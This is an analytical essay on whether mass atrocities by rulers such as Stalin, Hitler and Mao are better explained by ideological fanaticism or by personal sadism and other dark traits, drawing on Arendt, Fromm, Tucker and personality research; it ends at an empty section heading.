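# Ideological fanaticism and personal sadism as explanations of mass atrocity by rulers

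## What the two explanations claim and how to tell them apart

Mass killing is the intentional killing of large numbers of civilians by a state or armed group. The political scientist Jonathan Leader Maynard estimates in *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022) that between 80 million and 200 million people have died this way since the start of the twentieth century, many of them under a few dictators. Scholars disagree about why those rulers killed. One explanation is that they held a political, racial or religious doctrine as certain truth, and the doctrine identified people who had to be removed. The other is that they were cruel, vengeful or without empathy, and would have done great harm whatever ideology they held.

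In the Great Purge of 1936–38, Joseph Stalin's secret police tortured hundreds of thousands of people until they confessed to invented treason, and then executed them. To tell whether doctrine or character explains the purge, we can ask whether it would have happened under a milder Soviet leader who was just as sure of his Marxism, and whether it would have happened under Stalin, just as suspicious and vindictive, if he had held no doctrine and had run an ordinary military dictatorship. Doctrine explains the killing if only the mild believer would have purged, and character explains it if only the vindictive unbeliever would have. If neither would have, the killing needed both. If both would have, the cause may lie elsewhere, for instance in the Soviet state's fear of war.

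Nobody can run that experiment, so the argument depends on indirect evidence. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) argues for paying more attention to rulers' personalities, while *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives priority to doctrine. Both essays come from researchers who worry about who will control advanced AI, and the second acknowledges that its writers are not historians. Their definitions are still a good place to start because they distinguish things that most accounts of tyranny treat as the same.

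### What counts as mass killing

The Early Warning Project, which the US Holocaust Memorial Museum runs to forecast atrocities, applies the term when killers target civilians as members of an ethnic, political, economic or geographic group and at least 1,000 die within a year. It counts only killing inside one country, which suits forecasting but would exclude most of the Holocaust.

The word "intentional" is harder to apply than the number. The project treats deaths from starvation, forced relocation or forced labour as deliberate if the perpetrators were coercing civilians and could reasonably have expected many to die. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* uses a narrower definition. It includes the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, on the ground that Stalin deliberately made it worse, but excludes the famine of Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward, which it attributes to delusional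 theories about farming. Althaus and Baumann, by contrast, list the Great Leap Forward among the great atrocities in which Mao was directly involved. The disagreement affects the analysis of motive as well as the count, because if a ruler starves millions out of certainty in a false theory, that alone does not show that he wished to hurt anyone.

### Ideological fanaticism

The essay defines an ideological fanatic as someone who holds a doctrine with total certainty, divides humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and accepts any means to win, including mass violence. Fanatics are often as certain about a leader or party as they are about a set of ideas. Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, declared that "the Führer is always right", and the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia in the late 1970s, had a slogan that the party organisation "cannot make mistakes".

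Each part comes in degrees, and people can have one without the others. The essay imagines a "Bayesian Nazi", who holds Nazi views only as probabilities and so could change his mind. A person who is certain but hates nobody has no motive for mass harm, and a person who hates but will not use violence does little to act on the hatred. Strong conviction does not by itself make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King Jr. held radical views for his time, but he stayed open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and opposed violence.

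The philosopher Paul Katsafanas reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Fanaticism and Sacred Values* (2019). As Katsafanas reads them, Locke, Hume, Shaftesbury and Kant saw fanaticism as a failure of reason, in which the fanatic commits himself to an ideal, refuses to examine it, and claims some non-rational authority for it, such as a private revelation. Katsafanas objects that this description also fits a "true believer" who may be peaceful and tolerant. In his view, the fanatic also treats certain values as sacred and needs them to be unconditional to maintain his psychological unity. He feels threatened when others do not share these values, and he identifies with the group that does.

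Katsafanas illustrates this with Charles Freeman, a Massachusetts farmer and mail carrier whose case a Boston medical journal published in 1880. Freeman came to believe that God was testing him as God had tested Abraham, and he stabbed his daughter to death in her bed, sure that she would rise on the third day. When she did not, he was untroubled and explained that the word "day" in scripture has no fixed length. Nothing in the story suggests that he enjoyed the killing; the sacrifice was a test because he loved the child. He had not lost his ability to reason in general, either. Katsafanas stresses that the fanatic's failure of reason is local, and that he may argue and plan very well on matters outside what he holds sacred. A ruler's tactical skill is therefore poor evidence that he was a cynic.

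### Dark traits, and sadism in particular

Psychologists use the term dark traits for four correlated tendencies to harm or exploit others. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's importance and a hunger for admiration. Machiavellianism is the habit of manipulating and deceiving people for one's own ends, without concern for morality. Psychopathy combines callousness, boldness and impulsiveness with a lack of guilt. Sadism is taking pleasure in other people's suffering. Everyone has these traits to a greater or lesser degree, and a malevolent ruler is one whose dark traits are unusually strong, whatever he believes.

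Psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and sadism partly overlap. *Screening for Dark Personalities* describes a 28-question test of all four, developed in three studies with 2,527 participants. In the last study, of 660 students, the correlations between the traits ranged from 0.20 to 0.51, where 0 is no relation and 1 a perfect one. *Sadism and Personality Disorders* reports two meta-analyses in which sadism correlated most strongly with psychopathy (0.58), less with Machiavellianism (0.43 to 0.46) and only weakly with narcissism (0.26 to 0.27). The traits also predict different behavior. According to *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy*, narcissism best predicts aggression after an insult, Machiavellianism best predicts the effort people put into designing an online scam, and only sadism predicts willingness to work for the chance to hurt an innocent person.

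All four traits involve callousness, but sadism also involves pleasure in cruelty. In the interrogation rooms of the Great Purge, a callous officer could beat a prisoner because it was his job, and feel nothing. A calculating officer would beat him to get a signature and stop once he had it. A sadist would enjoy the beating and might well continue after the prisoner had signed. An observer would see much the same behavior from all three until the prisoner signed.

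Some researchers want to widen the definition of sadism to include cruelty in pursuit of dominance. The review *Sadism* argues against this, partly because pleasure is the one element common to every definition, and partly because a person who hurts others for power may be enjoying the power. Another reason to keep the narrower definition when discussing rulers is that nearly every dictator wants dominance, so the wider one would classify almost all of them as sadists.

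These measurements are hard to apply to rulers. The 28-question test omits questions about physically hurting people, because the answers tracked psychopathy as well as sadism. It therefore separates the two traits mostly by their milder forms, but the violent forms are the ones that matter here. Stalin never took such a test, so judgements of his character rest on orders, memoirs and the word of people who knew him. Althaus and Baumann also warn that historians may notice dark traits more readily in leaders who did great harm. If a historian infers cruelty from the killings and then explains the killings by the cruelty, the argument is circular, so the evidence of character has to come from something other than the killings.

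### Sorting rulers by belief and character

Since belief and character are separate things, they give four possible kinds of ruler.

| | Fanatical | Not fanatical |
|---|---|---|
| **Malevolent** | Adolf Hitler | Saddam Hussein |
| **Not malevolent** | Vladimir Lenin | Lee Kuan Yew |

Hitler's classification is the least disputed. Althaus and Baumann count Saddam Hussein among the malevolent dictators. The case against calling him a fanatic is that he changed his doctrine to suit his needs. He rose as a secular Arab nationalist and took up Islamic language in the 1990s. His regime's slaughter of Iraqi Kurds in 1988 fits that case less well, since Arab nationalism had little room for Kurds. In the same essay, Althaus and Baumann cite Lee Kuan Yew, who built modern Singapore, as a ruler who rose in a fairly autocratic system and governed with good results. His critics would point to the opponents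 he held without trial.

Lenin is the doubtful case. His fanaticism is well attested. In 1906 he called for "a desperate, bloody war of extermination", and in 1913 he wrote that Marxist doctrine "is omnipotent because it is true". He is not on either essay's list of rulers with dark traits, but that is weak evidence that he lacked them. In August 1918 he ordered Bolsheviks in the province of Penza to publicly hang at least a hundred rich peasants. The order was clearly an act of calculated cruelty, but his biographers disagree about whether it also shows that he was a cruel man.

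A better example for that cell is hard to find. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* holds that the leaders of fanatical movements "almost always" have highly elevated dark traits, and suggests that ruthlessness helps people rise to lead such movements. Hindsight of the kind Althaus and Baumann describe could produce the same pattern. Either way, the worst killers tend to fit both explanations, so a simple comparison of good and bad rulers cannot distinguish between them.

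Rulers can also commit atrocities for reasons other than belief or cruelty. According to a summary by NCJRS (1997), a US library of criminal-justice research, the psychologist Roy Baumeister's book *Evil* traces evil to four roots: material gain, threatened egotism, idealism and sadistic pleasure. Leopold II of Belgium, whose private colony in the Congo was among the deadliest regimes of its time, seems to have acted mainly out of greed.

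### The ruler, the inner circle and the killers

The ruler who decides on an atrocity, the inner circle that turns his decisions into orders, and the people who carry them out may have different motives. *What compels ordinary people to participate in unspeakable atrocity*, a King's College London article on Leader Maynard's book, separates the question of why governments begin campaigns of atrocity from the question of why ordinary people join in. According to the Perpetrator Studies Network's description of the same book, many scholars contend that perpetrators rarely seem ideologically committed and act more from self-interest or social pressure. Even if that is true of the men who did the shooting, it would tell us very little about Hitler, who had no superior to pressure him.

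The inner circle's motives are harder to identify. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* raises the possibility that some members of the Nazi party began with moderate antisemitism, voiced harsher views because their careers depended on it, and came to believe what they were saying. If so, an official may be an opportunist one year and a believer a few years later. Cruelty can also differ by rank. A camp guard's pleasure in hurting prisoners is not evidence that the ruler felt the same, unless the ruler chose such guards or knew of their conduct and approved.

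### The regimes

Adolf Hitler ruled Germany from 1933 to 1945 under a doctrine of struggle between races, in which "Aryans" had to defeat the Jews and other supposed inferiors. His regime murdered six million Jews, along with Roma, disabled people, Polish civilians and Soviet prisoners of war.

Stalin dominated the Soviet Union from the late 1920s until his death in 1953. He acted in the name of Marxism-Leninism, the doctrine that a disciplined party must lead the working class through revolution to communism. His main victims were peasants the state classed as rich, Ukrainians and Kazakhs who starved, members of national minorities, and fellow Communists.

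Mao led the People's Republic of China from its founding in 1949 until his death in 1976. He developed his own version of Marxism-Leninism, based on the peasantry and unending class struggle. Landlords and alleged counter-revolutionaries died in the early campaigns, and the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, targeted teachers, officials and party veterans, among others.

The Khmer Rouge under Pol Pot ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979 and tried to build a communist farming society without cities, money or markets. At least 1.5 million people died, according to E-International Relations. The dead included city dwellers, educated people, ethnic Vietnamese, Cham Muslims and many of the movement's own members.

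Islamic State, a jihadist group that held large parts of Iraq and Syria in the mid-2010s, followed a religious doctrine, unlike these secular ones. It killed Yazidis, Shia Muslims and Sunnis it judged not pious enough.

In the three communist cases, the rulers purged their own elites while they were killing outsiders. The article in E-International Relations describes this as a difficulty for explanations based on the leader's ideology. A doctrine of class war explains the killing of landlords more easily than the killing of old comrades, unless it also includes the belief that traitors hide inside the party.

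### Four tests

One test is to see what happened when the ruler changed but the doctrine did not. Althaus and Baumann point out that Nikita Khrushchev and Mikhail Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's Marxism-Leninism and did far less harm. This is good evidence that the ruler mattered, but weaker evidence about which of his traits mattered, since Khrushchev may have been kinder than Stalin or merely less certain of his beliefs, and he also inherited a country that had already been through the terror.

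The next test is whether the killing followed the doctrine even when it hurt the ruler's own interests, because a believer should then continue and an opportunist should stop. Katsafanas observes that most people give up a commitment when it demands too much of them, while the fanatic thinks his ideal worth any sacrifice. Killing that continues while it drains an army or endangers the ruler therefore counts in favour of belief. It does not exclude sadism, because sadistic people will also go to some trouble to hurt the innocent. The choice of victims helps to distinguish belief from sadism. A ruler who harms his own interests to kill precisely the people his doctrine condemns, and leaves alone others who would be easier to hurt, looks like a believer.

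A ruler's private remarks can help show whether he believes his public doctrine. Someone who uses doctrine only as an excuse has less reason to keep up the act among intimates, although in a police state he has some reason to pretend with them too. In a toast in 1937 Stalin drank "to the complete destruction of all enemies, themselves and their kin!" The words match his public line on the enemies of socialism, which is evidence against pure cynicism. But they also sound vengeful, and *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* acknowledges that the border between a leader's personality and his ideology is blurry.

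The last test is whether the cruelty went beyond what the doctrine required. Removing a class from power does not require torturing people who have already confessed, so such torture suggests a cruel character. But some doctrines explicitly demand cruelty. In 1918 a Bolshevik newspaper, *Krasnaya Gazeta*, promised to make its supporters' hearts "cruel, hard, and immovable", and Islamic State issued a pamphlet of questions and answers on when its fighters could enslave and rape captives. A fighter who kept to those rules may have acted out of obedience, enjoyment, or both. To identify excess, a historian first has to establish what the doctrine prescribed before the cruelty began, because a regime can add a rule afterwards to justify it.

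## The case for the ruler's personality

Every society has cruel and vindictive people, but very few of them ever kill anyone. An explanation of mass killing based on rulers' character must therefore also explain how such people come to run states. Althaus and Baumann argue that malevolent people seek power more eagerly than others, win it more often when the struggle for it is violent, and face little resistance once their power is absolute.

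### From dark traits to absolute power

High office offers the admiration that narcissists crave and the leverage over other people that Machiavellians want. *Mapping threats from terrorists and tyrants* (Ebner and Whitehouse, 2026) repeats an estimate by the political scientist Brian Klaas that about 1 per cent of the population has psychopathic traits, against about 3.5 per cent of people in senior leadership. On those figures more than 96 per cent of senior leaders are not psychopathic, so ambition among people with these traits does not by itself show that a ruler's personality explains mass atrocity.

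The violent contest for power matters more because it puts anyone unwilling to kill or betray at a disadvantage. In a stable democracy, a politician who murders his rivals goes to prison, but in a revolution or a collapsing state he may go unpunished and face less competition.

Althaus and Baumann argue that not all psychopaths are too reckless to win such a struggle. They say the standard psychopathy checklist mixes two sets of traits. One is cruelty, grandiosity, manipulativeness and lack of guilt, and the other is impulsiveness, quick anger and poor planning. The people they fear most have the first set without the second. Psychologists know little about these people because most studies of psychopaths recruit prisoners, and they stay out of prison.

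Such rulers can also appear decent. Churchill remarked that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, then added, "But I don't think that I am wrong about Stalin." The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm (1963) argued in *War Within Man* that Hitler and Stalin could not have seized power without posing as builders and protectors, because too few people would have followed them.

The harm a cruel man can do in office depends on what others let him do. A sadistic minister in a democracy can humiliate his staff, but Stalin could have people tortured. Althaus and Baumann contrast such men with autocrats who governed fairly well, among them Mikhail Gorbachev, Juan Carlos of Spain, the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius and Kemal Atatürk. Atatürk is an odd choice, because his army killed thousands of Kurds at Dersim in the late 1930s. Althaus and Baumann also argue by analogy with ordinary crime. Psychopathy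 is a strong predictor of homicide, including planned homicide, so it would be strange if it played no part when the murderer was a head of state. The analogy is imperfect because a ruler can kill by signing a list, which probably takes less callousness than killing someone face to face.

All of this is compatible with doctrine mattering too. Althaus and Baumann think malevolent people are drawn to violent doctrines and make them harsher once in charge, as happened to Marxism under Stalin, Mao and the Kims of North Korea. They concede that fanatical ideologies have plausibly affected history much more than leaders' personalities have. They argue for working on personality because tens of millions of people already oppose dangerous ideologies, while hardly anyone tries to keep malevolent people out of power. Someone could accept this argument about where extra effort would help and still believe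 that doctrine caused most of the deaths.

### Fromm's sadists and Tucker's Stalin

Fromm made the best-known attempt to diagnose these rulers in *The Anatomy of Human Destructiveness* (1973). According to Kushma's (1974) summary of its case studies, Fromm classed Stalin as a nonsexual sadist, Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, as an "anal-hoarding" sadist, and Hitler as a necrophile. "Anal-hoarding" is a Freudian label for a rigid, orderly and miserly character. Fromm used "necrophilia" to mean a nonsexual attraction to death and destruction.

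Fromm's book describes Stalin's habit of reassuring people whose arrest he had already ordered. Stalin may have enjoyed this, but it also made his victims less likely to flee or organise, so a ruler who took no pleasure in it might have done the same.

Fromm's definition does not help decide between these readings. He called sadism "the passion to have absolute and unrestricted control over a living being", and Robinson (1974) asked why he did not just call that authoritarianism. The complaint is fair, because Fromm's evidence often fits a ruler who wants total control but takes no pleasure in pain.

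Fromm wrote that in the years of success Hitler seemed to want only his enemies destroyed, but that at the end he took his deepest satisfaction in the ruin of everything, including the German people. A belief in German greatness hardly explains that. But Hitler also believed that a people defeated in the struggle between races deserved to perish, so conviction could have led him to the same end. Fromm's standard of evidence was also loose. He repeated a report that a soldier in the First World War had seen Hitler gazing in a trance at a decayed corpse. He admitted that the report was unproven but said it made good sense, which it does mainly to someone who has already accepted his diagnosis.

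Robert Tucker worked at the American embassy in Moscow in Stalin's last years and later became one of his main biographers. In *The Dictator and Totalitarianism* (1965), he complained that scholars had hardly improved on Plato's sketch of the tyrant. He based his own theory on the work of the psychoanalyst Karen Horney. According to his *Memoir of a Stalin Biographer* (1982), an anxious child may build an idealised image of himself and come to take it for his real self. He then has to keep proving it, which Horney called the search for glory. Since nobody can live up to such an image, he hates his own failings. He represses this hatred and directs it at others, above all those who fail to confirm his greatness, and he needs to triumph over them vindictively.

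In Moscow in 1951, Tucker wondered whether the genius whom *Pravda* praised every day was Stalin's idealised self. Most foreigners there thought Stalin merely tolerated the cult as useful propaganda. Unlike their view, Tucker's implied that Soviet policy served Stalin's neurosis and should therefore change quickly when he died. The government refused to let Tucker's Russian wife leave the country, and he told her that it would let her go if Stalin died.

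Stalin died in March 1953. Within weeks the police ministry announced that a group of mostly Jewish doctors accused of murdering Soviet leaders had been framed. The purge that had seemed about to follow never came. The government dropped its demand that the American and British embassies move away from the Kremlin, and the Korean armistice soon followed. In June Tucker and his wife left for the West.

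Few psychological theories of a dictator have been tested this way, although the record of the prediction is Tucker's own memoir. His colleagues at the RAND Corporation offered more ordinary explanations, such as outside pressure on the regime or the tactics of younger and more flexible leaders. Stalin's lieutenants also had good reason to stop a purge that might have reached them. These explanations account for the changes without Horney's theory, but most of them still imply that Stalin personally had been the obstacle to change, and his successors professed the same Marxism-Leninism.

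In 1956 Nikita Khrushchev's secret speech to the party congress gave Tucker testimony from someone who had worked beside Stalin. Khrushchev described Stalin editing his own official biography to strengthen the praise. One sentence Stalin inserted said that he never let his work be marred by "the slightest hint of vanity, conceit, or self-adulation". Khrushchev is unlikely to have invented this detail, although he had served Stalin loyally and had an interest in blaming a dead man for crimes they shared.

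Tucker's theory also offers a reason why Stalin killed so many old comrades, which a doctrine of class war explains poorly. The Old Bolsheviks remembered his real revolutionary past, which was rather spotty and contradicted the idealised Stalin. According to the Kirkus review of Tucker's *Stalin in Power*, the same need for glory drove Stalin to force the transformation of the country from 1928, by which he hoped to equal Lenin. Tucker came to believe that Stalin delighted in tormenting people he saw as enemies. He also believed that Stalin thought himself a righteous man and a good ruler.

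The historian Chris Ward, in *Commentary*, ranks Tucker's work among the most sophisticated attempts to trace the horrors of Soviet rule to Stalin's personality, but also reports von Laue's opposing view that circumstances formed Stalin's ambitions. Part of Tucker's history does not fit the theory of violent selection well. The New York Review of Books quotes him saying that the party accepted Stalin as leader by 1929 because many members agreed with his policies and trusted him to carry them out. Stalin schemed against his rivals in those years but did not yet have to kill them.

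### Rating a ruler nobody can examine

Fromm's and Tucker's accounts each depend on one person's interpretation of a ruler's life. Later psychologists have tried to make such judgements more systematic by giving several experts the same questionnaire.

Coolidge, Davis and Segal (2007), in *Understanding Madmen*, wrote to 19 academics who had studied Hitler for at least ten years and published on him. Eight replied and five took part. One of the three who declined said he would be guessing too much. Each of the five answered 225 questions about Hitler on a four-point scale from "strongly false" to "strongly true". They were asked to describe him as he was between 1907, when he was 18, and 1933, when he became chancellor, so that the effects of dictatorship would not affect their answers.

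The questionnaire gives T scores, which have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A score of 70 or more may indicate a disorder. Hitler averaged 76 for sadistic personality disorder and about the same for three other disorders. On a bell curve, roughly one person in 200 would score that high. American psychiatrists had already left sadistic personality disorder out of the 1994 edition of their manual. *Is Kim Jong-il like Saddam Hussein and Adolf Hitler?* (Coolidge and Segal, 2009) compares Hitler's results with ratings of the two other dictators.

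| Ruler | Raters | Sadistic | Paranoid | Antisocial | Narcissistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adolf Hitler | 5 historians | 76 | 78 | 78 | 77 |
| Saddam Hussein | 11 Iraqis who knew him | 81 | 79 | 77 | 74 |
| Kim Jong-il | 1 South Korean psychiatrist | 81 | 78 | 74 | 76 |

The historians' median correlation of 0.72 across all 38 scales makes their agreement look stronger than it was. The median was 0.55 on the 14 personality disorders, and one historian's ratings hardly matched the others' at all. The historians may also have agreed only because they had read the same memoirs. The Iraqis are better witnesses in this respect, since they had known Saddam for a median of 24 years. The profile of Kim is based on only one man's opinion.

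Ebner and Whitehouse instead coded 700,000 words by 20 leaders for signs of narcissism and of "identity fusion", in which a person feels an attack on the group as an attack on himself. They predicted that narcissists would kill particular opponents, that leaders fused with their group would kill on a larger scale, and that leaders with both traits would commit genocide. They report initial support for all three predictions, though as of July 2025 they were still writing up the results. If the pattern holds when they expand the database to more than 120 leaders, it would count against any theory based on dark traits alone, because narcissists who weren't fused with a group would have the lowest death tolls of the three types.

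### Circularity and hindsight

In 1993, the psychologist John Mayer proposed a "dangerous leader disorder" whose signs included murdering rivals and committing genocide. When he compared Hitler, Stalin and Saddam with Churchill, Eisenhower and the elder George Bush, the dictators met far more of the criteria. This was almost inevitable because the disorder was partly defined by such crimes, which also means that the diagnosis cannot explain why someone committed genocide.

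Coolidge and colleagues tried to avoid this by asking only about the years before 1933, but they admit that the raters, all historians who knew about Auschwitz, probably could not separate the earlier Hitler from the later one. Having the same experts rate Churchill or Franco on the same form would be a partial check. The researchers themselves suggest asking Nazi sympathisers and Holocaust deniers, who would be biased in Hitler's favour.

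Hindsight does not fully explain the scores in the table, however. If the raters had simply based them on death tolls, Hitler should have scored well above Saddam and Kim, but he scored lower than both on sadism. Different people rated each man, so the gap is weak evidence. Still, it does not support the idea that the most sadistic rulers kill the most people.

Some evidence of cruelty comes from acts that no doctrine or policy required. Althaus and Baumann cite the execution of the plotters who tried to kill Hitler in 1944. On Hitler's instructions, executioners hanged them with piano wire while a camera recorded their deaths, and his minister Albert Speer said that Hitler "loved the film" and had it shown repeatedly. If true, this is sadism in the strict sense, but the claim depends heavily on Speer, who spent his later life distancing himself from Hitler.

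### Whether power attracts the cruel or makes them

Evidence from before a ruler had supreme power best answers the circularity objection, and it also bears on whether absolute power turns ordinary politicians into monsters. Tucker's *Stalin as Revolutionary* (1973) lists what alarmed Lenin about Stalin in the early 1920s: his rudeness, his habit of letting personal animosity guide official decisions, and his lack of loyalty and consideration. Lenin could not have inferred these faults from the Great Purge, which came later, and they amount to vindictiveness, though hardly yet to sadism.

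Hitler's early record is less clear. After his failed putsch of 1923, a prison psychologist, Alois Maria Ott, visited him in his cell. Psychiatric Times' *Alois Maria Ott* describes a hysterical prisoner, foaming at the mouth, who meant to starve himself to death and wished he had a revolver to die sooner. His behavior showed despair and rage, but not pleasure in anyone's pain.

Althaus and Baumann accept that power tends to corrupt, but add that dark traits are fairly stable over a lifetime and partly genetic. This suggests that office often lets rulers act on tendencies they already had. A rough way to separate the two effects is to compare rulers who fought their way to power with rulers who did not have to. If power alone made rulers cruel, the two groups should behave alike. Several of the essay's better autocrats came to power peacefully: Franco chose Juan Carlos as his successor, the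 Politburo chose Gorbachev, and Marcus Aurelius was adopted by his predecessor. This fits the idea that violent contests select for cruelty. Kim Jong-il is an exception, since he inherited his position from his father and still received the highest sadism score in the table. These few examples were chosen for other purposes, so they cannot settle the question.

A reliable test of character could keep many malevolent people out of office if power mostly attracts them. But if power mostly creates them, candidates would pass the test and turn cruel afterwards, and only limits on the power of the office would help.

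### Why incentives are not enough

Some political scientists would say that neither character nor corruption is needed to explain a purge. Armies can overthrow dictators, so a great many dictators, whatever their temperament, have purged their officers. When Saddam Hussein took over Iraq in 1979, the country had been through several coups in two decades, and the plotters of 1963 had shot the ruler they deposed. A gentle man in Saddam's place might also have concluded that he had to kill to survive.

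Most people, though, would not act on such an incentive. Fromm observed that everyday life offers many chances to be cruel without punishment, and that many people pass them up or are revolted when others take them. Most people unwilling to murder colleagues never compete for power. Those who do hold it can resign, flee or share it, and many leaders have stepped down when their support collapsed. Even a ruler determined to stay has milder methods, such as rotating commanders or splitting the army into rival forces. An incentive to kill therefore works only on someone willing to kill for it, and that willingness is partly a matter of character. This argument loses some force in a country like Iraq, where rulers have learned from earlier coups that leaders who hesitate to kill risk being overthrown.

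Fear of coups also explains only the killing of people who could stage one. Generals and party bosses could threaten Stalin, but starving Ukrainian peasants could not, and Jewish children were no danger to Hitler. Personal vindictiveness doesn't explain these killings well either. A vengeful man usually has particular enemies in mind, but most of the people these two rulers killed were strangers to them, whom the regime had singled out by class, nationality or race.

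## The case for doctrine held with total certainty

A doctrine that condemns whole categories of people can give a ruler a reason to kill people he has never met. It can give the same reason to the thousands of officials, soldiers and informers whose help he needs. Few of them will enjoy cruelty as a sadist does, but many people who dislike cruelty will take part in it to protect a revolution or a nation, and will think well of themselves afterwards. Those who blame doctrine argue that killing by the million requires cruel people and also a justification that many others can share.

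### Killers who believe they are right

In *The Gulag Archipelago*, the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn compared Shakespeare's villains with Stalin's secret police, who had sent him to the camps for eight years. Iago knows that his motives are evil and come from hatred. Macbeth's excuses are so feeble that his conscience devours him. Such men "stopped short at a dozen corpses", Solzhenitsyn wrote, because they had no ideology. He argued that ideology makes a killer's acts seem good to himself and to others, so he hears praise instead of curses.

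Characters in plays are poor evidence of how far real villains will go. Solzhenitsyn also defined ideology broadly enough to include the conquerors' pride in their motherland and the colonisers' talk of civilisation. By that definition, almost every mass killing involves an ideology, even Leopold's in the Congo. He also saw causes other than belief, and wrote that a person can pass a threshold of evil, perhaps permanently, through the extent of his crimes or through absolute power. One colonel in his book roars with laughter as he remembers locking a group of old Jews in an ice-filled cellar, which sounds much more like sadism than duty.

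In their book *Virtuous Violence*, the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue more broadly that people who commit violence usually feel that it is right. In Quartz's *Most violence in the world is motivated by personal morality*, Rai writes that they analysed records of violence from homicide to torture, war and genocide, and found that the main motives were moral. But he also says, in a passage quoted in *How Could They?*, that people hate hurting others and can need training and social support to do it. A government that wants many killers therefore has to help them overcome their reluctance, and a doctrine is one way to do so.

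The book's chapter *Ethnic violence and genocide* (2014) applies the theory to lynching in the American South. Many whites believed that sexual contact between a black man and a white woman polluted their whole race, and the chapter treats this concern for purity as a moral motive that can lead, at its most extreme, to genocide. In 1899 a white mob mutilated a black man named Sam Hose and burned him in front of 2,000 people who had come by special excursion train. Men then sold pieces of his body as souvenirs. The crowd seems to have both felt righteous and enjoyed itself, so a moral motive does not exclude a sadistic one. It may even allow respectable people to enjoy cruelty they would otherwise be ashamed of. Fiske and Rai (2014), in *The prevailing wisdom*, accept that people who commit violence usually have several motives at once.

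Their theory also covers tavern brawls and honour killings. If most violence is morally motivated, a sense of being right cannot by itself explain why a few governments killed millions. A political doctrine adds a very large class of victims and a central authority that decides who belongs to that class.

### From certainty to killing

*Ideology and Terror*, a 1953 essay by the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, describes how a doctrine can lead to killing on that scale. Arendt, who had fled Nazi Germany, later made it a chapter of her book *The Origins of Totalitarianism*. She defined an ideology as a system that claims to explain every event by deducing it from a single premise. For the Nazis the premise was that history is a struggle between races, and for the Bolsheviks that it is a struggle between classes. Someone who reasons this way cannot learn from experience, because he already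 knows what any event must mean. If the facts contradict him, he can call the contradiction a stage in the process he predicted.

A ruler who is certain of his doctrine still has to explain why the harvest failed. Since he cannot blame the theory, he blames people, and when nobody admits to ruining the harvest, he concludes that the culprits are hiding. Arendt observed that totalitarian movements replace the idea of an enemy with that of a conspiracy, so that even real friendship looks like a cover. In the Shakhty trial of 1928, Soviet prosecutors blamed accidents and breakdowns in the Donbas coal mines on a secret plot by the engineers.

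Under such a doctrine, guilt no longer depends on what anyone has done. In Arendt's account, people are guilty if they stand in the way of history or nature, and members of an "inferior race" or a "dying class" do so merely by existing. The fanatic also has a psychological reason to hate them if, as Katsafanas holds, he feels threatened when others reject his sacred values. He cannot hope to persuade them, because he does not base these values on reasons he could defend. He therefore comes to see them as people to be dealt with rather than reasoned with, which Katsafanas regards as a denial that they are persons. Katsafanas says this can easily lead to rage and violence, though he calls it a disposition that other things can block.

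Mercy then becomes suspect. Katsafanas borrows from psychology the idea that a sacred value has infinite weight, so that believers feel defiled if they even consider trading it for something ordinary. An official who wants to spare a landlord's family because they seem harmless is proposing such a trade. Arendt wrote that, to these movements, anyone who accepted that some classes were dying and did not kill their members "was plainly either stupid or a coward".

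Members who fear that charge have a reason to sound more extreme than their neighbours. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes them outbidding one another to prove their loyalty and punishing the slightest dissent. Moderates fall silent or disappear, and the leader hears even less that might correct him. This helps explain why communist rulers killed so many of their own comrades. Arendt thought such a movement could never run out of enemies because its law of history always required someone to eliminate, so its executioners could later become victims themselves.

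The bidding does not require sincere belief. A cynic who wants to survive will denounce his colleagues as eagerly as a believer. Arendt said that the ideal subject of totalitarian rule was someone who could no longer tell fact from fiction, not the convinced Nazi or Communist. She noted that Heinrich Himmler picked SS recruits from photographs by racial criteria, without regard to their convictions. Her claim about sincerity covered only Hitler and Stalin, who she said took their ideologies "dead seriously". The political theorist Corey Robin writes in *The History of Fear, Part 4* (2013) that she later completely overhauled her theory of terror in *Eichmann in Jerusalem*.

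Arendt's account offers an alternative to Fromm's reading of Hitler's last months. She thought that regimes driven by an ideology tend to sacrifice the people it was meant to serve. Soviet workers lost even the rights they had held under the tsars, and Germany fought its war without regard for the minimum its own people needed to survive. A ruler who cares most about following his ideology to its logical conclusion may sacrifice his own nation without taking any pleasure in its ruin.

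The weak point is her claim that killing follows logically from the premise. Hitler and Stalin both liked to say that whoever says A must also say B and C. But a government can abolish landlords as a class by taking their land and giving them other work, and the German Social Democrats, who also began with Marx, ended up in parliament. A ruler needs a further belief to get from class struggle to mass murder, such as that members of the condemned class can never change.

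### Conviction before power

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that Hitler, Lenin and Mao held their doctrines before they took power, which makes it less likely that the doctrines were merely excuses. Hitler set out his racial theory and his case for violence in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, eight years before he became chancellor. That year he also said that violence without a spiritual base would be "wavering and uncertain", and that only a fanatical worldview could make it stable. Lenin called for a war of extermination in 1906, eleven years before the revolution. The essay gives no dated statement by Mao, but one example is his 1927 report on the peasants of Hunan, which defended a period of terror in every rural area.

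Althaus and his co-authors conclude that such men built totalitarian regimes because their beliefs required them. Someone who thinks that much of humanity is irredeemably evil can hardly let those people vote, publish and stand for office. They cite survey research in which ideological extremists on both the left and right support democracy less than other people do. This is consistent with their argument, although most people who dislike democracy never try to build a dictatorship.

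The dates are good evidence that supreme power did not create these beliefs. They do not show that belief alone caused the atrocities, because a violent character could have led a man both to a violent doctrine and to a violent regime. The essay suggests that narcissism drives some leaders to invent fanatical ideologies or repackage old ones. Lenin is therefore a more useful case than Hitler, because the evidence that Lenin had strong dark traits is much weaker.

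These men also went further in power than they had proposed in their earlier writing. *Mein Kampf* contained no plan for death camps. The Bolsheviks abolished the death penalty at the front as soon as they took power, and proclaimed the Red Terror only in September 1918, during a civil war. Their convictions made them willing to use terror, but the war probably affected when they used it and how much.

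### Same creed, different death tolls

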